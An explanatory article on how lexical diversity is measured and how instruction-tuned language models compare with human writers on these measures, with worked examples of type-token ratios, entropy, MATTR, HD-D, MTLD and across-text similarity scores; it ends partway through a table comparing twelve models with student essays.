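# Lexical Diversity in Instruction-Tuned Language Models and Human Writing

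## How language models choose words, and what lexical diversity means

Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text or collection of texts. Linguists have measured it in people since the 1930s, because it varies with factors such as a writer's proficiency in a second language. Researchers have also used it to look for signs of aphasia, a loss of language that follows brain damage. They now apply the same measures to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical study, researchers give a model and a group of people the same writing task and compare the vocabulary of the two sets of texts.

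A chatbot's essay may use more varied words than a student's essay on the same question, yet fifty chatbot essays on that question resemble each other more than fifty student essays do. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in one dataset, which contains student essays and 50 texts per prompt from each of 12 models. Distinct words made up 61–86% of the words in a model text, depending on the model, and 43% in a student essay. Among texts on the same prompt, however, the student essays were the least alike. Length probably explains part of the gap in distinct words, since short texts contain less repetition and most of the models had a cap on their output.

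Results in the wider literature are more mixed. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, a 2025 survey, reports that almost all the studies it covers found model text much less diverse than human text, and that only two found the opposite. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, reviewed earlier comparisons with ChatGPT and noticed that older models often scored below people and newer ones above. In their own experiment, 240 adults and four ChatGPT models answered one question from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Individual ChatGPT essays were more diverse than individual human essays on all six of their measures. So the age of the model matters, and the choice of human writers may matter too. It also matters whether researchers count words within one text or compare many texts with each other, though this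 is easier to overlook.

### Running words and types

The sentence "The dog chased the cat and the cat ran" has nine running words, counting every occurrence, and six types, or distinct words: *the*, *dog*, *chased*, *cat*, *and*, *ran*. The type-token ratio, the simplest measure of lexical diversity, is the number of types divided by the number of running words, here 0.67.

The name of that ratio comes from an older usage in which linguists called each running word a token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, now try to keep "token" for the units that a language model generates, which are often smaller than words. They also point out that even a count this simple depends on whether *They* and *they* are treated as one type, and whether *I'm* is treated as one word or two. Kendro and colleagues counted all the inflected forms of a word, such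 as *run* and *ran*, as one type. Another team might reasonably count them separately and get a higher figure from the same essay.

A text's vocabulary also grows more slowly than its length. By Jurafsky and Martin's rough figures, Shakespeare's works contain 884,000 running words and 31,000 types, a ratio of about 0.035. That is lower than the ratio for the sentence about the dog because the works are much longer, even though their vocabulary is far larger. A type-token ratio means little without the text's length, so researchers either compare texts of equal length or use measures that correct for length.

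Lexical diversity involves more than repetition. Kendro and colleagues use a scheme with seven dimensions: the length of the text, the number of types, the rate of repetition, how evenly the running words are spread over the types, how far apart repetitions fall, how much the words differ in meaning, and the presence of particular words that make a text seem more varied. A text can score high on some of these and low on others. A high score is also not good in itself. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, note that an untrained model with random settings could produce strings that have high lexical diversity but no value.

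### How a model generates text

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In Claude, a token averages about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Word pieces are useful because no list of whole words is complete, and a model can build an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next-token probabilities are 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. The software then draws one token at random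 in proportion to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If it draws *all*, the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

Because each token is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different texts. The texts tend to differ more when the model spreads its probabilities over more tokens, and settings such as temperature change that spread before the draw. Software that always picked the most likely token would in principle return the same text every time.

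The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text in some likely way, which may not be an answer. *LLM literacy series*, a university explainer, says the base model "isn't broken", because it was trained only to continue text.

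Instruction tuning is a second round of training, on examples of requests paired with suitable responses. A further stage usually follows, in which people or automated judges choose the better of two responses and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Many researchers call models that have been through both stages "instruction-tuned", while *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) calls them "aligned models". Both stages change the model's probabilities but not the cycle of scoring and drawing.

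Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, stress that developers now also train models extensively on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, where they reward correct answers but not necessarily clear ones. Comparing a current chatbot's writing with that of a group of students therefore measures the combined effect of all this training, and cannot by itself show that instruction tuning caused a difference.

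### One text and many texts

Within-text diversity is the variety of words inside one text. Across-text diversity is how much separate texts differ from each other. One can easily be high while the other is low. In an invented example, writer A and writer B each write two six-word texts.

| | First text | Second text | Type-token ratio of each text | Types that the two texts share | Type-token ratio of both together |
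|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | Rain fell and rain fell again | Dogs bark when other dogs bark | 4/6 = 0.67 | none | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Writer B | Storms swept quietly over sleeping towns | Storms swept slowly over sleeping towns | 6/6 = 1.00 | five | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Anyone who reads one text from each writer will think B has the richer vocabulary, but someone who reads all four will notice that B has written nearly the same sentence twice. Switching from A to B therefore raises within-text diversity and lowers across-text diversity. The last column shows that pooling each writer's texts reverses the ranking by type-token ratio, even though the measure and the words are the same.

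Real collections show a similar pattern. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, a 2026 study of pooled texts, found that people used a larger vocabulary of both words and phrases than models did. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in the human collection. Such a result is consistent with a finding that individual model essays have a wider vocabulary than individual human essays.

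Researchers call a fall in diversity across texts homogenisation, regardless of how diversity changes within each text. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) measured it in feedback on essays using Self-BLEU, a score that rises as texts in a set share more sequences of words. Self-BLEU was 45–98% higher for feedback from six models than for human feedback.

Diversity across texts can be measured over many answers to one prompt or over one answer to each of many prompts. Guo and colleagues call these per-input and across-input diversity. They measured only the second, so their results don't show how much a model varies when it gets the same question repeatedly. Texts can also vary in one respect but not in another. The 2026 paper *emb-diversity*, which describes a measuring tool, compared about 800 human and 800 model essays on the same topics. The average distance between essays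 in meaning was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the average distance in style was much larger for people (0.348) than for models (0.089).

### Two kinds of entropy

Many of these studies report entropy, but the term is used in two different ways. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how widely probability is spread over a set of options. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the options, where *p* is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits.

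Word-frequency entropy applies this formula to a finished text or collection. Here *p* is the share of running words that belong to a given type, so the entropy is high when a text has many types that occur about equally often. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, a 2026 paper that computes it for training data, calls it "token entropy", which could be confused with the other kind.

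Next-token entropy applies the formula to the probabilities a model assigns before it draws a token. The four options after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of about 1.75 bits. Yang and colleagues average this entropy over a whole generation and convert it into a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. For the single step in the example, the conversion gives about 3.4 tokens.

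Two imaginary programs, for which each word is one token, are enough to separate the two entropies:

- One program always produces "Storms swept quietly over sleeping towns", with complete certainty at every step. Its next-token entropy is 0. The finished text uses six types once each, so its word-frequency entropy is about 2.58 bits, the highest possible for six running words.
- Another program chooses at every step between *rain* and *fell* with equal probability. Its next-token entropy is 1 bit per step, but a text made of two types can never have a word-frequency entropy above 1 bit.

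Replace the certain program with the coin-tossing one and next-token entropy rises while word-frequency entropy falls. Make the opposite replacement and both changes reverse.

Next-token entropy is more closely related to across-text diversity, at least for repeated answers to one prompt. The effective number of different texts is the branching factor raised to the power of the length in tokens. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 3 allows 59,049 equally likely continuations, and a factor of 1.5 allows about 58. Yang and colleagues found that aligned models had branching factors roughly two to five times lower than their base models, which would leave far fewer different answers to the same prompt, though each answer could still contain many different words. Human writing can't be compared with model output on this measure, because the probabilities behind each word in a student's essay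 aren't available. Studies that report entropy for both human and model texts usually mean word-frequency entropy.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, give an example of such measures moving in opposite directions. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions and collected five explanations per question from each. They also measured how each model's probability was spread over the possible answers, using a form of entropy related to next-token entropy and scaled from 0 to 1. For Mistral-7B on a set of common-sense questions, this entropy fell from 0.736 to 0.268 after tuning, and the explanations for each question became more alike. Yet the share of distinct word pairs, their measure of surface variety, rose from 0.719 to 0.750, and it still rose when they matched the explanations for length and for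 the answer chosen. On two other question sets, the same model's share of distinct word pairs fell. The study has no human writers, so it can't show whether either version of a model resembles people.

### Why researchers measure it

Some researchers want to describe the style of models, which includes vocabulary and features such as sentence structure. Clark and colleagues found that recent models use more rare word combinations than people do. Single texts can be informative for this purpose, though Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, a test of repetitive AI writing, argue for sampling each task repeatedly. One varied answer reveals little about whether a model will repeat the same forms in its next nine answers.

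Other researchers ask whether people's writing is becoming more alike as they use these tools. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a 2025 paper, found that texts rewritten by models varied less in complexity than the originals. *Impersonal Statements*, a study of 83,160 college applicants, compared admissions essays from before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found that word choice became more varied while ideas became more alike. Applicants wrote these essays with or without a chatbot's help, so the results describe a population of writers and are only indirect evidence about any model's output.

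A third use is to judge text as training data. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models produced less and less diverse language. They count distinct words and phrases over a whole collection, because a count within a short moving window can miss phrases that recur across documents. For example, a developer who checked only the vocabulary of each document could miss that ten thousand documents all open with the same sentence.

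## How the measures are calculated and what distorts them

Most measures of lexical diversity start from three counts: the number of running words in a text (*N*), the number of types (*V*) and the number of times each type occurs. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug" has 13 running words and 8 types. *The* occurs four times, *sat* and *on* occur twice each, and the other five types occur once. The measures in the table are calculated from these counts, using formulas in which *p* is a type's share of the running words and Σ is a sum over all types.

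| Measure | Formula | Value for the sentence | A more diverse text scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (TTR) | V / N | 8/13 = 0.62 | higher |
| Root TTR, or Guiraud's R | V / √N | 2.22 | higher |
| Corrected TTR | V / √(2N) | 1.57 | higher |
| Maas index | (log N − log V) / (log N)² | 0.074 | lower |
| Word-frequency entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 2.78 bits | higher |
| Evenness | entropy / log₂ V | 0.93 | higher |
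| Simpson's index | Σ p² | 0.17 | lower |
| Share of types used once | types that occur once / V | 5/8 = 0.625 | higher |

The entropy is 2.78 bits, the sum of 0.523 from *the*, 0.415 each from *sat* and *on*, and 0.285 from each of the five types that occur once. Eight types reach their maximum entropy, 3 bits, when all are equally frequent, so the evenness is 2.78/3, or 0.93. If *the* occurred six times and seven other words once each, the text would still have 13 running words and 8 types, so the type-token ratio would stay at 0.62, but the evenness would fall to 0.84.

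Simpson's index, in the form shown here, and the Maas index fall as diversity rises. This form of Simpson's index is the probability that two running words picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same type. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) uses it. Other researchers subtract it from 1 to get the probability of two different types, which is 0.83 for the example sentence and rises with diversity. Both versions are named after Simpson. The value of the Maas index depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give 0.074 for the sentence, and base-10 logarithms give 0.170. Some researchers calculate the share of words used once by dividing by running words (5/13, or 0.38) instead of types.

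The Zipf and Heaps exponents describe curves, and one sentence is too short to estimate either. To find the Zipf exponent, α, researchers rank the types from most to least frequent and fit the frequency at rank *r* as C / r^α. A larger α means that frequency drops faster down the ranking, so a few types account for more of the text. The Heaps exponent, β, describes how fast the number of types, V, grows with the number of running words, N, in the formula V = K × N^β. For 2,000 human texts from 11 domains, Dubois and colleagues measured an α of 1.20 and a β of 0.59. They fitted β across texts of different lengths, not within each text, so it also reflects differences between the kinds of text that tend to be short and those that tend to be long.

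### Why length distorts the counts

If a writer's habits never change and their vocabulary grows as V = 3 × N^0.7, where V is the number of distinct words and N is the total number of words, then each new word is more likely to be a repeat as the text gets longer.

| Running words | Types | TTR | Root TTR | Maas index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 199 | 0.50 | 9.9 | 0.019 |
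| 1,000 | 378 | 0.38 | 11.9 | 0.020 |

The type-token ratio falls by a third between 100 and 400 words, even for the same writer. Root TTR was an early attempt to correct this, but it overcorrects, so the same writer appears more diverse as the text gets longer. It would stay constant only if vocabulary grew with the square root of text length (β = 0.5). Corrected TTR is root TTR divided by √2, so it has the same fault. The Maas index also rises, but higher values mean lower diversity, so it wrongly indicates a loss of diversity.

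Root TTR is still popular. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2024) suggest that one reason is its fairly strong correlation with language proficiency. But proficient learners also write and speak at greater length, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from their vocabulary. When chatbots are compared with students, a cap on the length of the model's output favours the model on TTR and the student on root TTR.

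### Measures that cut texts to a common length

Better measures estimate what the type-token ratio (TTR) would be if every text had the same length. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) does this by averaging the TTR over every window of *w* consecutive words. A text of *N* words has *N* − *w* + 1 such windows. If *w* is 50, the first window covers words 1 to 50, the second covers words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text. A five-word window fits into the example sentence in nine positions. Five of these windows contain no repetition and four contain *the* twice, so MATTR is 41/45, or 0.91.

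HD-D, named after the hypergeometric distribution, is the expected TTR of a random sample of *n* running words, often 42, drawn from anywhere in the text. If a type occurs *f* times in a text of *N* words, the probability that the sample contains it at least once is 1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding these probabilities for all types gives the expected number of types in the sample, and dividing by *n* gives HD-D. For samples of five words from the example sentence, the probability is 0.902 for *the*, 0.641 each for *sat* and *on*, and 0.385 for each of the others. The total is 4.11 types, so HD-D is 0.82. An older measure, vocd-D, approximates the same quantity by drawing random samples. With samples of only two words, HD-D carries the same information as Simpson's index without replacement.

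MATTR and HD-D differ here even though both use five words at a time. The two occurrences of *sat* are seven words apart, as are the two of *on*, so HD-D's random samples can include both occurrences but MATTR's five-word windows cannot. For this reason, Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, calls MATTR a local measure and HD-D a global one. If an essay's conclusion repeats much of its introduction, the repetition will generally lower HD-D and leave MATTR almost unchanged.

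The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is also local, but its segments vary in length. A program starts with the first ten words and adds one word at a time until the TTR falls below 0.72. Then it starts a new segment. MTLD is the number of running words divided by the number of segments, so a higher value means repetition builds up more slowly. The last segment is usually incomplete and counts as a fraction, (1 − its TTR) / (1 − 0.72). The program then repeats the procedure backwards from the end of the text and averages the two results. In the example sentence, the TTR reaches 0.70 at the tenth word in either direction. The three words left over contain no repetition and count as zero segments, so MTLD is 13.

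### Which measures withstand changes in length

The *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) described MATTR as independent of text length, and Covington and McFall published the method in 2010. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010) compared MTLD with five other indices in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* and found it resistant to changes in length. In a later study of interviews with 1,281 Japanese learners of English, Kyle and colleagues found that adjusted versions of MATTR and MTLD were reliable across different lengths, while root TTR and the vocd-D and HD-D family were not.

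Bestgen argues that the case against HD-D comes mainly from a flawed test. The usual test, parallel sampling, compares the score of a whole text with the average score of its halves, thirds and quarters. A stable measure should give nearly the same score each time. But a word that occurs once in each half counts as a repetition in the whole text and in neither half, so there is a good reason for a global measure's score to change. Bestgen instead divides the text into groups of two, three or four consecutive words and randomly assigns one word from each group to each sample, so that even the shorter samples span the whole text.

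Bestgen ran four tests, including both of these, on ten measures and 411 essays by learners of English. The type-token ratio, root TTR and the Maas index did very badly. The remaining measures mostly had an agreement above 0.90, where 1 means that length makes no difference. MATTR did slightly better than MTLD. HD-D reached at least 0.9993 in every test except parallel sampling.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula for HD-D describes random sampling, so a test that shortens texts by random sampling can only confirm that HD-D is stable, as Bestgen acknowledges about one of the four. Texts with three of every four words removed are also unlike anything people write. One of the paper's reviewers suggested a better test, in which people would write complete essays of different lengths on the same topic. Until someone does this, it seems safe to reject TTR and its simple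 transformations, but much less safe to rank HD-D, MATTR and MTLD.

### The size of the window or sample

For any measure that cuts texts to a common length, someone has to choose that length. Bestgen calls this a second length problem and finds that it affects all of the measures. The choice can even reverse which of two texts ranks as more diverse. In an invented example, two texts have 100 running words each. Text X has 50 types that occur twice each, while text Y has one type that occurs 41 times and 59 that occur once. Y has more types over the full 100 words, but random samples of 50 words would contain more types on average if they came from X.

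| | HD-D with samples of 42 words | HD-D with samples of 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Text X | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Text Y | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The sample size can determine which text scores as more diverse. Frequent words influence the score most in small samples, and rare words matter more as the samples grow. Real texts are much less lopsided than Y, but Bestgen found that the ranking of learners' essays also changed with the sample size. The practical effect was modest. For example, the correlation between HD-D and essay quality stayed between 0.285 and 0.342 in one collection and between 0.480 and 0.515 in the other.

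Bestgen advises computing HD-D with several sample sizes and checking that the conclusion stays the same. Researchers who care about rare words could instead set the sample size to the length of the shortest text, and those comparing their work with earlier studies could keep to 42.

MATTR scores from different studies are often not comparable because the studies use different window sizes. Kendro and colleagues used 50 words, a common choice in research on language learners, while the *MATTR* function in koRpus, a package for the programming language R, defaults to 100. The imaginary writer above would score about 0.93 with the shorter window and 0.75 with the longer one. A gap of that size could easily be mistaken for a difference between human and machine writing.

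MATTR also gives unequal weight to different parts of a text. With a 50-word window, the first word of a text falls into only one window, but a word in the middle falls into 50. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, illustrates this with an artificial 200-word text in which 48 words occur once and one other word fills the remaining 152 places. With the same window size, MATTR is 0.176 if the 48 words are together at one end and 0.338 if they are in the middle. HD-D is the same in both cases. In essays by learners of Italian, words used once were more common near the ends of some texts and in the middle of others. Bestgen therefore recommends MATTR for tracking how diversity changes through a long text, and HD-D for scoring a text as a whole unless the researcher has a reason to prefer a local view.

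### Very short texts

Even measures that correct for length can be undefined or unreliable for short texts. MATTR with a 50-word window and HD-D with 42-word samples cannot be calculated for a 40-word email. MTLD can, but the result may be an extrapolation. Suppose an 80-word text has 64 types and its TTR never falls to 0.72. The whole text is then one incomplete segment, which counts as (1 − 0.80) / 0.28, or 0.71 of a segment. MTLD is 80 / 0.71, or about 112, which is longer than the text. If one of the new words had been a repeat, MTLD would be 105.

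MTLD's extrapolation can produce absurd values. Dubois and colleagues raised a model's temperature until much of its output was nonsense, and reported an average MTLD of 15,265 for texts that averaged 443 tokens. This shows only that the texts contained hardly any repetition. A few such texts can dominate an average, so a study that reports mean MTLD should also report how long the texts were and how widely the scores varied.

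Kyle and colleagues describe a small study of how text length affects the measures, using spoken answers from 38 people, cut to between 50 and 200 words. No measure was completely independent of length, although MTLD became stable at around 100 words. In a larger study of 4,542 learner essays, cut to the same range of lengths, MATTR was the most stable of nine measures. Both studies used parallel sampling, the method that Bestgen criticises, so they give only a rough idea of the minimum length a text needs.

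### What counts as a word

All of these scores also depend on how a program handles capitals and punctuation. Written as an ordinary sentence, the example becomes "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug." A program that treats *The* and *the* as different types finds 9 types instead of 8, and the ratio rises from 0.62 to 0.69. If it also counts the full stop as a word, the ratio is 10/14, or 0.71. In longer texts, counting punctuation lowers the ratio because the same few marks recur. Chatbot output may also contain asterisks and other formatting marks that a student's essay lacks, and researchers need to remove them before counting.

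Lemmatising reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that *run* and *ran* count as one type. Kendro and colleagues lemmatised their texts, but Bestgen did not lemmatise the learners' essays. "He runs and she ran while they run" has eight words and eight types, but lemmatising leaves only six types and lowers the type-token ratio from 1.00 to 0.75. Without lemmatising, a text that mixes past and present tenses gains types from grammar alone. Lemmatising matters more in languages with many inflected forms than in English.

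Counting a model's tokens instead of words also changes the result. A tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens, some of which recur in other words, so the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens is not the text's type-token ratio, which is based on words. Two models may split the same text differently, so token counts are a poor basis for comparing them.

Misspellings distort comparisons between models and people. Most programs count *believe* and *beleive* as two types, and models rarely misspell words, so these errors inflate the human score. The effect is largest for measures that depend heavily on rare words, such as the share of types used once and HD-D with large samples.

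The writing task also affects the score. Kyle and colleagues review studies in which the diversity of learners' texts differed between task types and even between two argumentative essay prompts, though one study found a negligible difference between the prompts. A model's stories and a student's argumentative essays are therefore a poor comparison, even when their lengths match.

### Jarvis's dimensions

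Jarvis (2013) argues in *Capturing the Diversity in Lexical Diversity* that a stable measure could still leave out much of what people mean by a varied vocabulary. He compares words with species. Ecologists judge a forest's diversity by more than its number of species. If two forests each have 100 trees of ten species, the one with 91 oaks and a single tree of each other species is less diverse than the one with ten trees of each. Ten species of oak also differ less from each other than an oak, a palm and a pine do. Jarvis holds that the usual indices, from TTR to MTLD, all estimate the rate of repetition, which is only one dimension of lexical diversity.

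The seven-dimension scheme that Kendro and colleagues use grew out of this argument, and they measured six of the dimensions.

| Dimension | What it describes | How Kendro and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | length of the text | number of running words |
| Abundance | size of the vocabulary | number of types |
| Variety-repetition | how often words recur | MATTR with a 50-word window |
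| Evenness | how equally the running words are spread over the types | an index derived from Shannon entropy |
| Dispersion | how far apart repetitions fall | relative number of repetitions within 20 words of each other (a low score means high dispersion) |
| Disparity | how much the words differ | mean number of words that share a sense in WordNet, a database of word meanings |
| Specialness | particular words that make a text seem more varied | not measured |

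The disparity measure rises when a text contains more synonyms, and Kendro and colleagues treat a higher value as more diversity. But words that share a sense differ less in meaning, so a higher value could just as well indicate lower disparity.

They also state, citing Bestgen, that the measures other than volume and abundance do not vary with text length. Bestgen tested MATTR but not evenness, disparity or dispersion. Evenness, at least in its simplest form, can change with length. The first six words of the example sentence, "the cat sat on the mat", have an entropy of 2.25 bits and an evenness of 0.97, compared with 2.78 bits and 0.93 for all thirteen. Entropy rises because there are more types, and evenness falls because *the* keeps recurring. Comparing texts fairly on either measure still requires that they be similar in length.

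Human judgements give some support to the idea that several dimensions matter. *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis, 2021) compared measures with people's ratings of the diversity of vocabulary in essays. Abundance predicted the ratings best, followed by volume and variety. Abundance and variety together explained 74% of the variance in the ratings. Kyle and colleagues, summarising the same study, report that the ratings correlated at 0.60 with HD-D, 0.51 with MTLD and 0.49 with MATTR.

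Abundance, the best predictor of what readers perceive, depends heavily on text length, which linguists have tried for a century to remove from their measures. Researchers should correct for length if they want to know whether a model and a student draw on different vocabularies when they write the same amount. But if the question is whether readers will find a chatbot's essay richer, its greater length may be part of the answer.

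### Syllables and readability

Word length does not appear among Jarvis's dimensions, but some comparisons of models with people report syllable counts alongside type-token ratios. The monosyllable ratio is the share of running words with one syllable, and the polysyllable ratio is the share with many, often three or more. Flesch Reading Ease combines syllables with the length of sentences:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

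A higher score means an easier text. A 100-word text with five sentences scores about 77 if it has 130 syllables and about 43 if it has 170.

The monosyllable ratio, polysyllable ratio and Flesch Reading Ease don't measure diversity. Like the example, "the elephant waited underneath the canopy and the crocodile waited underneath the balcony" has 13 running words and 8 types, with the repetitions in the same places, so its TTR, entropy, evenness, MATTR, HD-D and MTLD are the same. But the monosyllable ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.38, the polysyllable ratio rises from 0 to 0.46, and Flesch Reading Ease drops from 109 to 18. A text that repeated *international* a hundred times would have the highest possible polysyllable ratio but only one type.

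Some researchers distinguish word complexity from lexical diversity. *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015), a study of writing about an online game, treats syllables per word and the share of complex words as measures of word complexity. Other researchers do not clearly separate the two concepts. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) lists the length of the longest word in a text among the methods for measuring lexical diversity, though it adds that the method is not very popular.

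Syllable counts measure word length, which also reflects register, the level of formality that suits a situation. A report that uses *utilise* and *approximately* instead of *use* and *about* will have more syllables, whether or not it repeats itself. Children also generally write with shorter words than adults. If a chatbot uses more polysyllabic words than a class of school students, the difference may come from the students' age or from the formality of the chatbot's style. Comparing the chatbot with adults writing in the same register would help to separate the two.

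### Measures for many texts

Pooling reversed the ranking of writers A and B, and with longer texts the reversal can be much larger. If a program produces ten identical texts of 100 words, each with 70 types, their mean TTR is 0.70. Joined, they have 1,000 words but still only 70 types, so the pooled TTR is 0.07. Ten people might each write 100 words with 60 types, of which 20 occur in all ten texts and 40 appear only in that writer's text. Their mean TTR is lower, at 0.60, but the pool contains 20 + 10 × 40 = 420 types, so the pooled TTR is higher, at 0.42.

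Pooled ratios are comparable only between pools of equal size, because the ratio falls as text gets longer. The imaginary writer's TTR had already fallen to 0.38 at 1,000 words without any copying. MATTR doesn't help with a pool, because a short window misses repetition between texts. Ten identical texts joined end to end would score almost the same as one of them.

Distinct-n extends the type-token ratio to sequences of *n* words. It is the number of different sequences divided by the total number of sequences, so distinct-1 is TTR. The example sentence has 12 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 10 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.83. Distinct-3 is 10/11, or 0.91, and distinct-4 is 1. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, add up the four ratios and call the sum the n-gram diversity score. The example sentence scores 3.36 out of a possible 4.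 To measure diversity across texts, researchers apply distinct-n to the joined texts, but the result mixes repetition within each text with repetition between texts.

Pairwise similarity avoids this mixture. Researchers compare every text with every other text and take the mean of the results. For *m* texts there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs: 1,225 for 50 texts and 124,750 for 500, which is why such scores are slow to compute for large collections. A higher mean indicates lower across-text diversity. The comparison itself can take several forms:

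- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug" share *the*, *sat*, *on* and *the*, four words out of six, so the similarity is 0.67.
- Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four that one text has in common with another. The same two phrases share 4 of 6 words, 2 of 5 pairs, 1 of 4 triples and none of the 3 longer sequences. BLEU multiplies the shares before taking a root, so without a correction the score is 0.
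- Embedding similarity uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning or style. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two texts can score high without sharing any words, so this is not a measure of lexical diversity in the strict sense.

Self-BLEU also varies between implementations. Shaib and colleagues compare texts in pairs, but other software scores each text against all the others at once. Scores from the second method tend to rise with the number of texts, because each text has more chances to find a match.

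The compression ratio is calculated on all the texts joined together, without comparing pairs. It is the size of the joined texts divided by their size after compression by a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher ratio means less diversity. Some descriptions invert the fraction. Gzip can only match strings within about 32,000 characters of each other, or some 5,000 words of English. In a large collection it will therefore miss many repetitions between distant texts, and the order of the texts can affect the result.

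To find out which diversity scores are worth reporting, Shaib and colleagues computed nine of them for summaries of 500 news articles. The summaries came from six instruction-tuned models and from journalists. Average length ranged from 52 words for the journalists to 133 for StableLM, which also appeared the least diverse on most of the scores. The researchers attribute that mainly to length. The effect of length is clearer in the articles themselves, which averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62 and an n-gram diversity of 2.64. The first three sentences of the same articles appeared more diverse on both measures, with a lower compression ratio (2.37) and a higher n-gram diversity (3.04).

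Scores based on the type-token ratio all correlated strongly with length, pairwise similarities moderately, and self-BLEU only weakly. Self-BLEU's weak correlation may be partly an artefact, because seven of the nine sources of text had a self-BLEU of 0.003 or less, which left little variation for length to explain. Similarity based on BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, hardly differed between any of the sources.

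Many of the scores were near duplicates. The compression ratio correlated so well with most of the others that Shaib and colleagues recommend it as a quick substitute for them. They suggest reporting it with self-BLEU and self-repetition (which depends on how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text). They also recommend a second compression ratio, calculated after replacing each word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on). It measures repeated sentence patterns rather than vocabulary, but it showed more differences between human and model summaries than any other score.

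Text length has to be reported with all of these measures. Shaib and colleagues also tried cutting every summary to the length of the shortest, which made the scores directly comparable. They call this crude, and impractical for published rankings, because a new model with shorter output would require recomputing the old scores, and the old texts may no longer be available. Cutting essays also removes their endings, which may be where separate texts resemble each other most.

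## Twelve models and student essays: vocabulary, entropy and syllables

Smith and colleagues collected about 3 million texts from 12 models and found that distinct words made up 61–86% of a model text but only 43% of a student essay. Their paper appeared in May 2025, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them. When the researchers compared texts in the same dataset with each other, they found the opposite result.

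Each model wrote 50 texts for each of 5,015 prompts, or 250,750 texts per model. Fifteen of the prompts came from PERSUADE, a corpus of argumentative essays by American school students, which also supplied the 25,000 human texts. The other 5,000 came from the training data of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), an OpenAI model wrote the 52,000 instructions in that data, starting from 175 human-written examples.

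| | Distinct words (%) | Entropy ratio | Lexical diversity score | Monosyllables (%) | Polysyllables (%) | Output cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 | – |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 18.1 | 6.1 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 250 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.0 | 17.8 | 5.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | none listed |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 60.6 | 16.6 | 512 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 64.3 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 65.3 | 13.9 | 512 |
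| Llama 3 70B | 60.6 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 67.0 | 12.9 | 512 |

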